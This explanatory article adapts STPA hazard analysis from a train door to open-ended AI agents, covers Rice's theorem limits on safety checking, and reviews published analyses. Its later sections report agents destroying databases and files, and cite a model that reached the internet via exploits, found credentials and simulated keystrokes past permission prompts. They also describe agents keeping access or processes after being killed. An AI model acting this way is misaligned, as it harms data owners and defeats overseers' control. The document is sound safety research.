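# Listing unsafe control actions for AI agents with open-ended action spaces

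## What is an unsafe control action, and how is a list of them made?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Its main product is a list of unsafe control actions, which are commands that can lead to a dangerous state when a controller gives them, withholds them or mistimes them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote the handbook that recent analyses of AI systems still cite for the method.

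Fault tree analysis and other older methods start from broken parts, such as a stuck valve or a relay that fails to close. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensitive sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors also produce false signals when the legs unfold. Nobody had written this into the software's requirements, so the software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

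Analysts have recently begun to apply STPA to advanced AI (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026), and AI agents are an obvious candidate. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification for connecting models to other software, lists database queries, calls to other programs and computations as examples. In STPA's terms, the agent is a controller and its tool calls are control actions.

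A train's automatic door is a far simpler controller, small enough to show the whole method. It is the running example in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012), and Thomas (2013) developed it further in a doctoral thesis with the same title.

### Hazards and the control structure

An analysis has four steps. The analyst decides which losses and hazards matter, models the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and then identifies loss scenarios, which explain how those actions could occur.

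A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that, in worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. If the plant releases radioactive material, the wind may carry it toward people or away from them. Engineers can do something about the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose. The list should usually have no more than seven to ten hazards, and it should not name broken parts, which are causes and are considered later.

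For the train door the losses are injuries: someone falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or someone is trapped inside during an emergency. Thomas derives three hazards from them:

- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not at a platform.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of what commands what. A controller is any program, person or organisation that issues commands to something else and receives feedback from it. The thing it commands is the controlled process, which may be a machine or another controller. For example, air traffic control directs a flight crew, and the crew directs the autopilot. A control action is a command by which the controller tries to change or maintain the state of the controlled process.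 To choose its commands, a controller needs a decision rule (the control algorithm) and a representation of the controlled process's state (the process model), which feedback keeps up to date. If the process model is wrong, as it was for the Mars lander, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when it follows its control algorithm correctly.

In the example, the controller is the door controller and the controlled process is the train doors. The process model must include everything relevant to the three hazards: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether the doorway is clear and whether there is an emergency. Thomas gives the controller four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing.

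A downward arrow in the diagram means that the controller can send a command, not that the process will obey it. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to label the arrow with the type of command, such as "open/close valves", instead of just "Commands" when they know the type. The specific labels matter for the third step, in which the analyst goes through the commands one by one.

### The four ways a command can be unsafe

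An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context, given worst-case surroundings. The absence of a command can qualify as well. For each command the analyst considers four types of UCA, which Leveson and Thomas call provably complete:

1. The controller does not provide the command, and a hazard follows.
2. The controller provides the command, and a hazard follows.
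3. The controller provides a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the command too soon or applies it too long.

The list is usually a table with a row for each command and a column for each type. Thomas filled it in as follows for the two main door commands.

| Command | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
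| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | In an emergency evacuation (H-3). After closing, with a person or obstacle in the doorway (H-1). At an ordinary platform stop (no hazard). | While the train is moving (H-2). While the train is out of line with the platform (H-2). | Before the train has stopped or after it has started (H-2). Late in an emergency (H-3). Late at an ordinary stop (no hazard). | Opening cut short in an emergency (H-3). Opening cut short at an ordinary stop (no hazard). |
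| Close | Before the train moves off (H-2). | With a person or object in the doorway (H-1). During an emergency evacuation (H-3). | Too early, before passengers have finished getting on or off (H-1). Too late, after the train has started (H-2). | Closing cut short, with the doors not fully shut (H-2). |

Thirteen of the entries are UCAs and three are not. The three harmless ones all concern ordinary stops, where doors that stay shut, open late or open only partway would annoy passengers without leading to H-1, H-2 or H-3. If the railway counted inconvenience as a loss, it would add a matching hazard, and all three would become UCAs. The list therefore depends on the hazards from the first step. An analyst who finds a plainly dangerous command that matches no hazard has probably left one out and should revise that step.

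Some entries overlap, which makes the table slightly untidy but does no other harm. For example, opening the doors "before the train has stopped" is the same event as opening them "while the train is moving", so that event appears in two columns.

The fourth column applies only to commands that last. If "open" is a signal that the controller holds until the doors are fully apart, the controller can stop sending it too soon. If "open" and "stop opening" are two separate commands, neither has a duration, and the same danger appears in another row as a stop command given too early. The handbook analyzes an aircraft brake both ways and finds the same dangers. According to Thomas, early trial applications of STPA did not include "applied too long" in this column, and it was added in 2011 after a more systematic search found hazardous actions that earlier analyses had missed.

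A program can lay out the table. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary code creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and a language model then fills in the slots. The engineer still has to supply the candidate control actions in a short description of the system, which is the tool's input.

### How to write an entry, and what it is for

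Table cells are shorthand. Written out, a UCA has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. One of the door entries becomes:

> The door controller (source) provides (type) the open command (control action) while the train is moving (context) [H-2] (link to hazard).

Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. For example, we can't tell if "open the doors" is dangerous without knowing where the train is and what it is doing. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers would never have built in a command that was unsafe in every context. Each entry must therefore specify the conditions under which an otherwise useful command does harm. These may include the state of the process, the surroundings, earlier actions or the settings of the command itself.

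Analysts tend to make two mistakes when they write the context. The first is to give the result instead, as in "provides the open command, and a passenger falls out". This doesn't tell a designer what to prevent, because it leaves out when the command is wrong. The second is to describe the controller's reading of the situation, as in "provides the close command when it wrongly registers the doorway as clear". The wrong reading is only one possible cause of the UCA. The context should be the actual condition, a person in the doorway, and analysts look for the causes in the fourth step.

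Analysts also need to replace "too early" and "too late" with the specific condition that makes the timing unsafe. Thomas gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures an arriving vehicle. The rule "must not capture the vehicle too early" is of little help to an engineer or an operator, but people can design for "must not capture the vehicle while its thrusters are on."

A UCA does not have to cause harm every time. The doors might open on a moving train while everyone is seated, but STPA is a worst-case method, so the UCA stays on the list. It stays even if the design already has a safeguard. If a mechanical lock held the doors shut at speed, the list would still include "provides the open command while the train is moving", because the lock might fail and because nobody would want the controller to send that command.

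Once the list exists, the analyst inverts each entry into a constraint on the controller. Thomas inverts the example above into a rule that the controller must not give the open command while the train is in motion. The analyst inverts the other types in the same way, and *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives a pattern for each column. An omission becomes a duty to act, so the controller must provide the open command when the train is at rest and there is an emergency. A timing entry becomes a deadline, so the controller must open the doors within a number of seconds that the engineers set, counted from when the train stops in an emergency. A duration entry becomes a rule about when to stop the control action. The constraints serve as safety requirements for whoever builds the controller.

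### Context tables

An analyst who fills in the four columns by thinking hard about each command may still miss some contexts. Thomas proposed a more systematic procedure, the context table, to reduce that risk.

The analyst takes one command and uses the hazards to identify the variables that matter to it. H-1 involves a person in the doorway, so the state of the doorway is a variable. The train's motion and position come from H-2, and the presence of an emergency comes from H-3. The analyst then gives each variable a set of possible values, which can be coarse. A train's speed is continuous, but for the door all that matters is whether it is zero. "Emergency" can stand for fire, smoke, toxic gas and anything else that calls for an evacuation. The values must still cover every possibility. Thomas points out that "door open" and "door closed" are not exhaustive, because a door can be partly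 open.

Next the analyst lists every combination of values and judges each one twice, once for giving the command and once for withholding it. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values. The door has four variables with two values each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rows, and a fifth such variable would make 32. Many rows merge, because one value often settles the matter whatever the others are. The table for withholding the open command shrinks to five rows:

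| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Combinations covered | Hazardous to withhold the open command? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At rest | No | At platform | Clear | 1 | No |
| At rest | No | At platform | Person in doorway | 1 | Yes |
| At rest | No | Not at platform | Either | 2 | No |
| At rest | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | No |

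Withholding the command is thus hazardous in five of the sixteen combinations. The table for giving the command needs only three variables, since the state of the doorway makes no difference, but it has extra columns for commands that come too early or too late. Opening the doors is hazardous whenever the train is moving, and also when it is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. If the train is stopped in an emergency, the doors should open, and opening them late is hazardous.

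People who know the system make the judgements in the last column, and some are hard. If the train has stopped away from a platform and someone is caught in the door, Thomas assumes that the doors should stay shut while a crew member comes to help, so that the person does not fall out. This case gets its own row. A fire on a moving train is harder, because opening the doors risks a fall and keeping them closed traps people with the fire. The door controller has no good way to resolve this, so Thomas suggests changing the train so that people can move to the neighbouring cars and the brakes come on at once.

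Finding such conflicts is a large part of the procedure's value, and a program can do it. HP means that providing the command in a given context causes a hazard, and HNP means that not providing it causes a hazard. A safe controller must withhold the command wherever HP is true and give it wherever HNP is true. If both are true in the same context, no controller can be safe there, and the engineers have to change the design or choose the lesser hazard. Thomas tested a valve that isolates the steam generator of a nuclear power plant. Four variables again gave sixteen contexts, and in seven of them closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. All seven involved a rupture or leak while the other cooling systems were inadequate. Consultation with nuclear engineers and regulators suggested that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these contexts. This is only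 one case study, but it concerns a real type of plant that specialists had already examined at length.

A program can also generate the candidates. Thomas defines a hazardous control action by four elements, (S, T, CA, C): a controller S, a type T that is either "provided" or "not provided", a control action CA that S can issue, and a context C that gives each variable exactly one value. A hazardous control action must also cause at least one of the system's hazards. The program combines every controller, type, command and context. For the door, with four commands, two types and sixteen contexts, it would produce 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 candidates. Engineers then remove the harmless ones. For every "provided" candidate, they also consider timing, since opening the doors of a stopped train in an emergency is harmless in itself but hazardous if it happens late. They never have to think of a new candidate,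 because the full set already contains every hazardous one. This holds only if the inputs are complete, including the set of commands that each controller can issue.

### Commands with a parameter

The door's open command has no setting, but many commands do, and the right command at the right time can still be unsafe if its setting is wrong. Leveson and Thomas include this in the second type, "provided", which they divide into three sub-cases: contexts where the command is unsafe at any setting, contexts where it is unsafe because the setting is insufficient or excessive, and contexts where it is unsafe because the direction is wrong.

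An aircraft's automatic wheel brake is one example. Braking during a normal takeoff is unsafe, however gentle it is. During the landing roll, the aircraft needs braking, but too little will not slow it enough, and uneven braking between left and right will make it veer off its path. Each case is a separate unsafe control action with its own constraint, such as a minimum braking level, which engineers specify later.

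The train door would need the same sub-cases if its commands included settings. If the close command set the closing force, too much force could crush an arm and too little could leave the door ajar. If the open command specified a side of the train, choosing the wrong side could open the doors onto the track. All of these sub-cases assume a setting with a size or a direction, since "more", "less" and "the other way" have no meaning without one.

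### Loss scenarios

The list of UCAs covers what must not happen, but not why it might happen. In the fourth step, the analyst explains why by writing two kinds of loss scenarios.

The first kind explains how a UCA could occur. Leveson and Thomas name four general reasons: the controller breaks down, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. For example, if the UCA is that the door controller provides the close command while a person is in the doorway, one likely cause is that its process model shows the doorway as clear. The analyst must then explain why the model is wrong. A sensor may have failed, or its signal may have arrived late or corrupted. The designers may also have left out the feedback signal, in which case the door can close on someone even though every component works as designed.

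In scenarios of the second kind, the controller issues the right command but the process does not carry it out, so no UCA is involved. In an evacuation, for example, the controller might send the open command at the correct moment to a door whose motor has lost power. Analysts who include security also consider, for both kinds of scenario, an adversary who forges the feedback or blocks the command.

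This last step has been the least structured of the four, and beginners often get stuck in it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure that gives scenarios a fixed structure, much like the five-part form of a UCA, so reviewers can look for gaps.

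## Why can the actions of a general-purpose agent not be listed in the same way?

The train door had four commands, and the analyst knew all of them before the analysis began. Filling in the table is harder for an AI agent, even though its tools have names and there may be only three or four of them.

### A maintenance agent

Suppose that a company has an AI agent that looks after its servers. The agent has a shell (a program that carries out typed commands on a computer), the credentials for the customer database, and an email account. The disk of the customer database server is nearly full, and an engineer asks the agent to free some space. The agent is the controller and the server is the controlled process. Three hazards are enough for this example:

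- M-1: customer records are missing or wrong, and no intact copy exists.
- M-2: customers cannot reach the database.
- M-3: people without authorisation can read customer records.

The agent can run a shell command, send a query to the database or send an email. For the shell, an analyst might write:

| Type | When is "run a shell command" unsafe? |
| --- | --- |
| Not provided | The disk is about to fill, and the agent runs no command that frees space (M-2). |
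| Provided | The agent runs a command that destroys, blocks or exposes customer records (M-1, M-2, M-3). |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes old database files before the backup of those files has finished (M-1). |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent interrupts a command that is moving database files to another disk (M-1). |

The entries for omission, timing and duration look reasonable, but each describes an action narrower than "run a shell command", such as deleting or moving files. The analyst thought of these actions from experience, and the four columns don't show how many more there are. The omission entry also assumes that the agent is responsible for keeping the disk from filling up.

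The "provided" entry is harder to complete. It needs a context, but no description of the server can supply one, because in any state some commands are dangerous and others are fine. For example, "while the server holds live customer data" fails because the agent has to run commands on that server to do its job, and most of them, such as the one that reports remaining disk space, do no harm. "While a backup is running" has the same problem. The analyst ends up describing the command by its effect, such as destroying, blocking or exposing records, which amounts to saying that the agent must not run a harmful command.

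That entry only restates the hazards, because it gives a result in place of a context. The analyst of the door could fix this mistake by asking when the command was wrong, but for a general-purpose agent there is no better answer to put in. In the same cell for a coding agent, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists running shell commands "that exceed scope of assigned task".

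### What the list takes for granted

The listing method works for the door because it relies on several unstated assumptions that are true of doors but not of the maintenance agent.

In a conventional system, designers choose the commands. Leveson and Thomas derive control actions from responsibilities. For example, a flight crew has to decide when the aircraft needs braking, so the crew must have a way to send a braking command. Every command on the analyst's list therefore has at least one proper use. No engineer would fit a customer database server with a button that erases the database and every backup. But if engineers give an agent a shell on that server, the agent can compose a command that does this, because the shell accepts any text. An analysis that looks only for unsafe contexts of useful commands would not naturally include a command that nobody would ever want.

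A general-purpose agent's responsibilities are also vague. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to agents but limit their work to agents with one narrow task, such as resolving calendar conflicts. They argue that the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. The maintenance agent gets a new responsibility each time an engineer types a request, and most requests come after the analysts have finished.

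The agent's tools also overlap, whereas the door controller had only one way to open the doors. The agent can send email from the shell and, if it has the database credentials, query the database from there too. If an analyst finds that a certain deletion is unsafe and the company blocks it in the query tool, the agent can still make the same deletion through the shell.

The door's "open" command is also the same command every time, so whether it is dangerous depends entirely on the context. Some accidents with agents fit this pattern. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. An analyst could record this as an ordinary UCA, because wiping a database is often harmless in a test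 environment but was unsafe in production.

For program text, danger can also lie in the content. Compare these two commands:

- `rm -rf /data/tmp`
- `rm -rf /data /tmp`

Both commands delete folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The first removes a folder of temporary files. The second has one extra space, so it removes the whole data folder and a separate folder called `/tmp`. The server, time and task can be identical, so context cannot distinguish the two. An agent made a similar mistake during a routine backup, when it took a developer's home directory for a temporary copy, deleted the entire profile directory and then replied "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. Whether an email is safe can also depend on its exact wording. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues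 use as their example sends the user's coworkers a notice about a moved meeting, which is harmless unless it mentions that the user has a medical appointment.

An action's danger can also depend on its content and context together. A coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder that redirects to another place on the disk, so a deletion that follows one removes files outside the folder named in the command. Recognizing the danger requires looking at both the command and the disk.

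STPA's checks on command settings do not work on the text an agent writes, even if we treat the agent as having a single command, "run", with the text as its setting. The checks need a size or a direction, and text has neither. `rm -rf /data /tmp` is not a stronger version of `rm -rf /data/tmp` in the way that hard braking is a stronger version of gentle braking. We could rank commands by how many files they delete, but we would be ranking effects, not text, and would first have to work out what each command does. The ranking would also be a poor guide to harm, because deleting a single encryption key could make every customer record unreadable, while deleting 50,000 temporary files may be exactly what the engineer wanted.

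Finally, an agent can change the control structure while it runs, which the door controller cannot do. Leveson and Thomas let analysts start with an incomplete diagram and leave out specific actuators until the fourth step, but they expect engineers to fill in the details as the design develops. Suppose the maintenance agent writes a script that deletes exported files more than thirty days old, and schedules it to run every night. The script frees space, and the agent's session ends. Two months later an accountant saves the only copy of some customer records in that folder, and thirty days after that the script deletes them. The script was a controller and it issued an unsafe control action, but it did not exist when the analysts drew their diagram.

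The agent could also start a service that keeps running or create an account that another program later uses. One safety constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires the company to revoke any credentials the agent derived and remove any accounts or services it created if the agent has used permissions beyond its task and losses have occurred. This is a sensible cleanup rule, but it doesn't help an analyst list the commands those services might issue before they are removed.

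### How long the list would be

Treating every possible command as a separate control action would produce far too many to analyze. A standard English keyboard produces 95 printable characters, counting the space, so a command of exactly 40 characters has 95⁴⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁷⁹. Nearly all of them are gibberish. But even if only one in 10⁵⁰ is a working command, about 10²⁹ remain, and a computer that judged a billion of them every second would need about four trillion years. Agents also often write scripts that are thousands of characters long, which have far more possible forms.

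For the door, a program could generate all 128 candidates, and engineers could then judge them. This doesn't work for a general-purpose agent, because no program can list all the candidates.

The number of contexts also grows, though less dramatically. The door needed only four two-valued variables, but a database server could easily need twenty, such as whether it is in production, whether the last backup finished, whether a second copy is up to date, and whether a folder contains junctions. Twenty such variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. An engineer who judged one row a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to finish the table for a single command.

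Merging rows helps if the command is specific. The command that reports free space is harmless in every row, so its million rows merge into one. The rows for "run a shell command" hardly merge at all, because no fact about the server determines whether an unspecified command is safe. It is also unclear which twenty variables to choose, because they depend on the command as well as the hazards, whereas the door's variables followed from the hazards alone. Junctions matter for a deletion but not for a restart, and an analyst who had never seen a junction make a deletion go wrong might well leave them out.

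### Why a steering angle is easier

An analyst can list a very large set of possible actions by grouping them into a few categories. The train's speed had infinitely many possible values, and the analyst replaced them with "at rest" and "moving". A steering angle also has infinitely many values, and engineers analyze steering systems without listing every one. To list an agent's commands, an analyst would need to find a similar way to group them.

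This works for steering for two reasons. First, nearby angles have similar effects. Turning the wheel by 10.1 degrees instead of 10 puts the car in almost the same place, so an engineer can test a few angles and draw conclusions about a whole range. Second, it is easy to tell which range an angle belongs to. The safe range may depend on the car's speed and the road surface, but sensors can measure those, and the controller then only has to compare two numbers.

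Shell commands lack the first property, as the example of the extra space showed. An analyst who has found a thousand commands harmless knows little about one that differs from one of them by a single character. The analyst can still define a few groups that cover every command. In any given context there are just two, the commands that lead to a hazard and the commands that don't, so the list is as short as the one for the train's speed. But someone then has to decide which group a particular command belongs to, and a result from the theory of computation limits how well any procedure can do that.

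### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever erase the customer table. Suppose one could. Take any program, P, and build a new one that first runs P in isolation, where it can't touch the table, and then erases the table. The new program erases the table exactly when P finishes, so we could learn whether P finishes by running the checker on the new program. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can work this out for every program. Since a shell command can start any program, the same limit applies to shell commands.

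In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this kind of argument to a gatekeeper that must approve or refuse the programs an AI assistant writes. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, which took it past two million, and it found no such number.

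If a program breaks a rule of the form "never do X", anyone who watches it for long enough will see the violation. But for some safe programs, no amount of watching can confirm that they will never break the rule.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) extend the argument from single programs to agents. They model an agent as a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run a program and reads the output. They prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a program that behaves the same way as a known dangerous one. A list of forbidden programs does not solve this, because every program has infinitely many equivalents. For example, adding instructions that never run changes a program's text but not its behaviour.

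These results concern idealized machines with unlimited memory and time, so they don't strictly apply to real agents. If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can simulate it for T steps and see what happens. However, Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some programs, which is no faster than running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

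Franco and Gershenson find something similar for agents with limits on running time, on the size of the values they handle and on how much history they keep. These limits make it possible to determine whether an agent is safe, but doing so is intractable. For example, one kind of checker can only query which action an agent would choose after a given history. If the history holds 100 entries, each zero or one, this checker needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ + 99 queries, or about 10³⁰, to be right about every agent.

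They also prove that no algorithm can produce the correct list of dangerous programs for every limit on program length. A complete list exists for each limit, because only finitely many programs fall within it. A UCA table with one row for every harmful script below a certain length would likewise be well defined, but there is no general method for writing it down.

### What the theorem leaves possible

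Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs by what they do, but it doesn't prevent anyone from judging a particular program. For example, an engineer can see that `df -h`, which reports how full the disks are, deletes nothing. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules about a program's text, such as "the command is one of these five", which a computer can always check.

Restricted programs can be checked too, if the checker may reject those it cannot analyze. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits a program only if it can prove the program safe, so it rejects some safe programs. In another approach, proof-carrying code, every program must come with a proof that a machine can check.

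In either case, the gatekeeper only needs a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and excludes every forbidden one. It can admit or reject the remaining safe programs. For the maintenance agent, the gatekeeper might only have to admit programs that report disk usage, compress old logs and empty one folder of temporary files.

A finite record can prove that a program has done something, but it cannot always prove that a program will never do something. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require visible acts where they can. For example, a log of the agent's first few steps can show that it followed the rule "The agent completes a backup before its first deletion."

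The impossible cases also seem to be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a very simple simulated computer. About 1.6 percent of them ever performed the forbidden operation, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of them. The programs that defeat such tests are designed to do so. This result is more reassuring about accidents than about attacks, because STPA assumes worst-case surroundings, and an attacker who can influence what an agent writes has a reason to look for the hard cases. Random programs are also a poor model of what agents write, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges.

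The simulated computer also differs from a database server in a way that probably matters more to an analyst than Rice's theorem does. The simulated computer had one instruction that was always forbidden, so a checker only needed to find out whether a program would reach it. The server has no such instruction. The engineer asked for files to be deleted, and deleting them is harmful only if they are the wrong files. The command `rm -rf /data/old` finishes almost at once and does exactly what it appears to do. Whether it is safe depends on whether anyone still needs that folder, and it may be that only someone elsewhere in the organization, such as an accountant, knows.

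## What have published analyses of AI agents put in their lists?

The maintenance agent's analyst had no good entry for the cell where "run a shell command" meets "provided". The most direct attempt to fill such a cell for a real AI agent is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, in which Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues analyze a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. Other teams have mostly studied AI systems with a few named commands, or have treated the AI as the controlled process, so they faced the problem in a milder form or not at all.

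### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct a typical company from public documents, such as safety frameworks and risk reports. They assume it monitors its agents, runs at least some of them in sandboxes and has people review agent-written code before it enters the shared codebase. They study the danger that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

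Their control structure has three controllers and seven control actions. A software engineer can kill a running instance of the agent, send it chat commands or change its permissions. A safety and security oversight team can also kill an instance or replace its output with a more trusted model's response. The agent, which acts on the company's codebase, can write code and execute shell commands.

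The two groups of actions differ greatly in size. Killing an instance is the same command every time, like opening the train door, while "write code" and "execute shell commands" together cover nearly everything the agent could do to a computer.

The analysis produced 22 unsafe control actions (UCAs): 11 for the engineer, five for the oversight team and six for the agent. The table's entries for the agent are below, slightly shortened.

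| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write code | The engineer has given a valid instruction, and the agent writes no code. | The code contains security vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content. | The agent writes code before it has the complete task specification. The agent writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task or told it to stop. | (blank) |
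| Execute shell commands | The task requires shell commands, and the agent does not run them. | The commands exceed the scope of the assigned task. | (blank) | (blank) |

The two timing entries are the best of the six. Each describes a condition that someone could check in a log, and a designer can build a safeguard from it, such as a rule that discards any code the agent writes after a stop command.

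The entry for not writing code also names a condition, a valid instruction from the engineer, but its link to a hazard is weak. The table links it to safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities and to tasks beyond what the company has validated, and it is hard to see how an agent could cause either by writing nothing. Thomas likewise did not count the train door that stays shut at an ordinary stop as a UCA, because it does not lead to a hazard.

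The omission entry for shell commands includes a context, but a vague one. It describes the agent failing to run "necessary" commands when the task "requires" them, which gives the same condition twice and identifies neither a command nor a system state. The maintenance agent's analyst could at least name a specific state, such as a full disk.

In the remaining column, "provided", the entry for code describes what the code contains but gives no condition under which writing it is unsafe. A reviewer can look for vulnerabilities and backdoors, but "other harmful content" covers everything else that might do damage. Whether a piece of code is a vulnerability also often depends on the system around it, which the entry leaves out. For example, an agent might write a function that passes text straight into a database query. The function may do no harm if only the company's own nightly jobs call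 it, but if a public web form calls it, an attacker can use it to read the database.

The entry for shell commands is closer to a context, because it compares the command with the assigned task. But whether a command is within scope doesn't determine whether it is harmful. For the maintenance agent, deleting `/data/old` is within scope and may still destroy records that someone needs. An agent exceeds its scope if it checks the clock on a server nobody mentioned, even though this does no harm.

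The public documents behind the analysis contained more specific material. Carlucci and colleagues cite incidents that Anthropic recorded with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which chained exploits to reach the internet, found credentials in the part of the file system that describes running programs, simulated keystrokes to get past permission prompts, and edited a tool server while it was running. None of these four tricks has its own entry, but all of them fit under "exceed scope of assigned task". The broad wording has the advantage of also covering tricks that nobody has seen yet. However, each trick calls for a different safeguard, and the entry doesn't include a condition that a designer could use to build any of them.

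### Blank cells

Nine of the table's 28 cells contain only a dash. They are the seven duration cells and the timing cells for replacing output and executing shell commands.

A blank duration cell makes sense for killing an instance, which takes only a moment, but less so for shell commands, some of which run for hours. The maintenance agent's table had entries in both of the cells that are blank here, including one for an interrupted command. Carlucci and colleagues describe an interruption that stops a multi-step operation halfway and leaves the system corrupted, but they attribute it to the people who kill the agent. The agent could cause the same problem by interrupting its own processes.

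The table gives no reasons for its dashes, so a reader can't tell whether the analysts considered and rejected a cell or could not fill it. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* avoids this by requiring the language model to fill every slot with either a UCA or an explanation of why none applies.

### From 250 scenarios to 35 types

In the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate loss scenarios for every UCA. They divided scenarios with an unsafe command by whether the controller's feedback was correct, and scenarios where a safe command wasn't carried out by whether the command reached the process. The model produced about 250 scenarios, roughly 11 per UCA. The team found them far too granular for such a simple control structure and had a separate instance of the model group them into types. They report approximately 30 types, but their table lists 35. Some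 are quite informative. In one, the engineer changes the agent's permissions, but the agent keeps its old access through a stored credential. In another, processes the agent started keep running after someone kills the agent.

Eleven of the types explain how the oversight team might fail to kill an instance that is producing harmful output. Only two explain why the agent might run shell commands beyond its task. It may misunderstand what the task includes, or it may act on information that was accurate somewhere else. The researchers' interest in oversight probably explains part of the difference. The wording may also matter, since a model that has to explain a UCA has more detail to use if the UCA specifies a situation.

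One type supplies the context missing from the entry on harmful code. It describes output that is safe in isolation but creates a vulnerability when combined with the system's existing state. The table links this type to the UCA in which the agent writes no code, which looks like a numbering error. An analyst could return to the third step and use this condition to write a more specific UCA, such as "the agent writes a function without input checks when a public form supplies the function's input."

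### AI systems with nameable commands

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems. A linear regression model warns doctors that a premature infant may be developing sepsis. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. Artists use the third system, which generates images from text, to make storyboards for videos. Rismani and colleagues found that the UCA step worked "with minimal modification", but they had to interpret the four types carefully. Whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on technical timing.

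Their unsafe control actions fell into three groups. Some were malfunctions, such as a pump failing to release the required insulin. Others were poor design decisions or misuse, such as developers choosing a bad threshold for a safety filter. The rest came from poor coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements.

An analyst can name the commands in the two medical systems. The warning system either raises an alarm or does not. An insulin dose can be too large or too small, so STPA's checks on settings apply to it as they do to an aircraft's brakes.

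The image generator is the closest of the three to a general-purpose agent, and Rismani and colleagues had to deal with its open-ended uses before they reached the UCA step. They note that a system boundary around "use of the demo" would be too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They therefore drew the boundary around generating and sharing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. Inside it, people enter prompts, apply filters and decide whether to publish, and an analyst can list those actions. The UCA step needed little modification partly because the analysts had already narrowed the system. They do call for "targeted adaptations" to STPA as a whole, but most of these concern the other steps. The adaptations include a wider range of losses, components that are controllers in one setting and controlled in another, and loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities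 change after its safeguards were designed.

### The agent as the controlled process

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) treats people as the controllers and the AI as part of the controlled process. It explicitly excludes systems in which an AI is an automated controller. The control actions in its main table are generic: deploy the AI system, grant it access, constrain its operation, or use a kill switch. The hazard is a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met". Analysts of specific systems are meant to use the table as a set of prompts and replace the placeholder with their own hazards.

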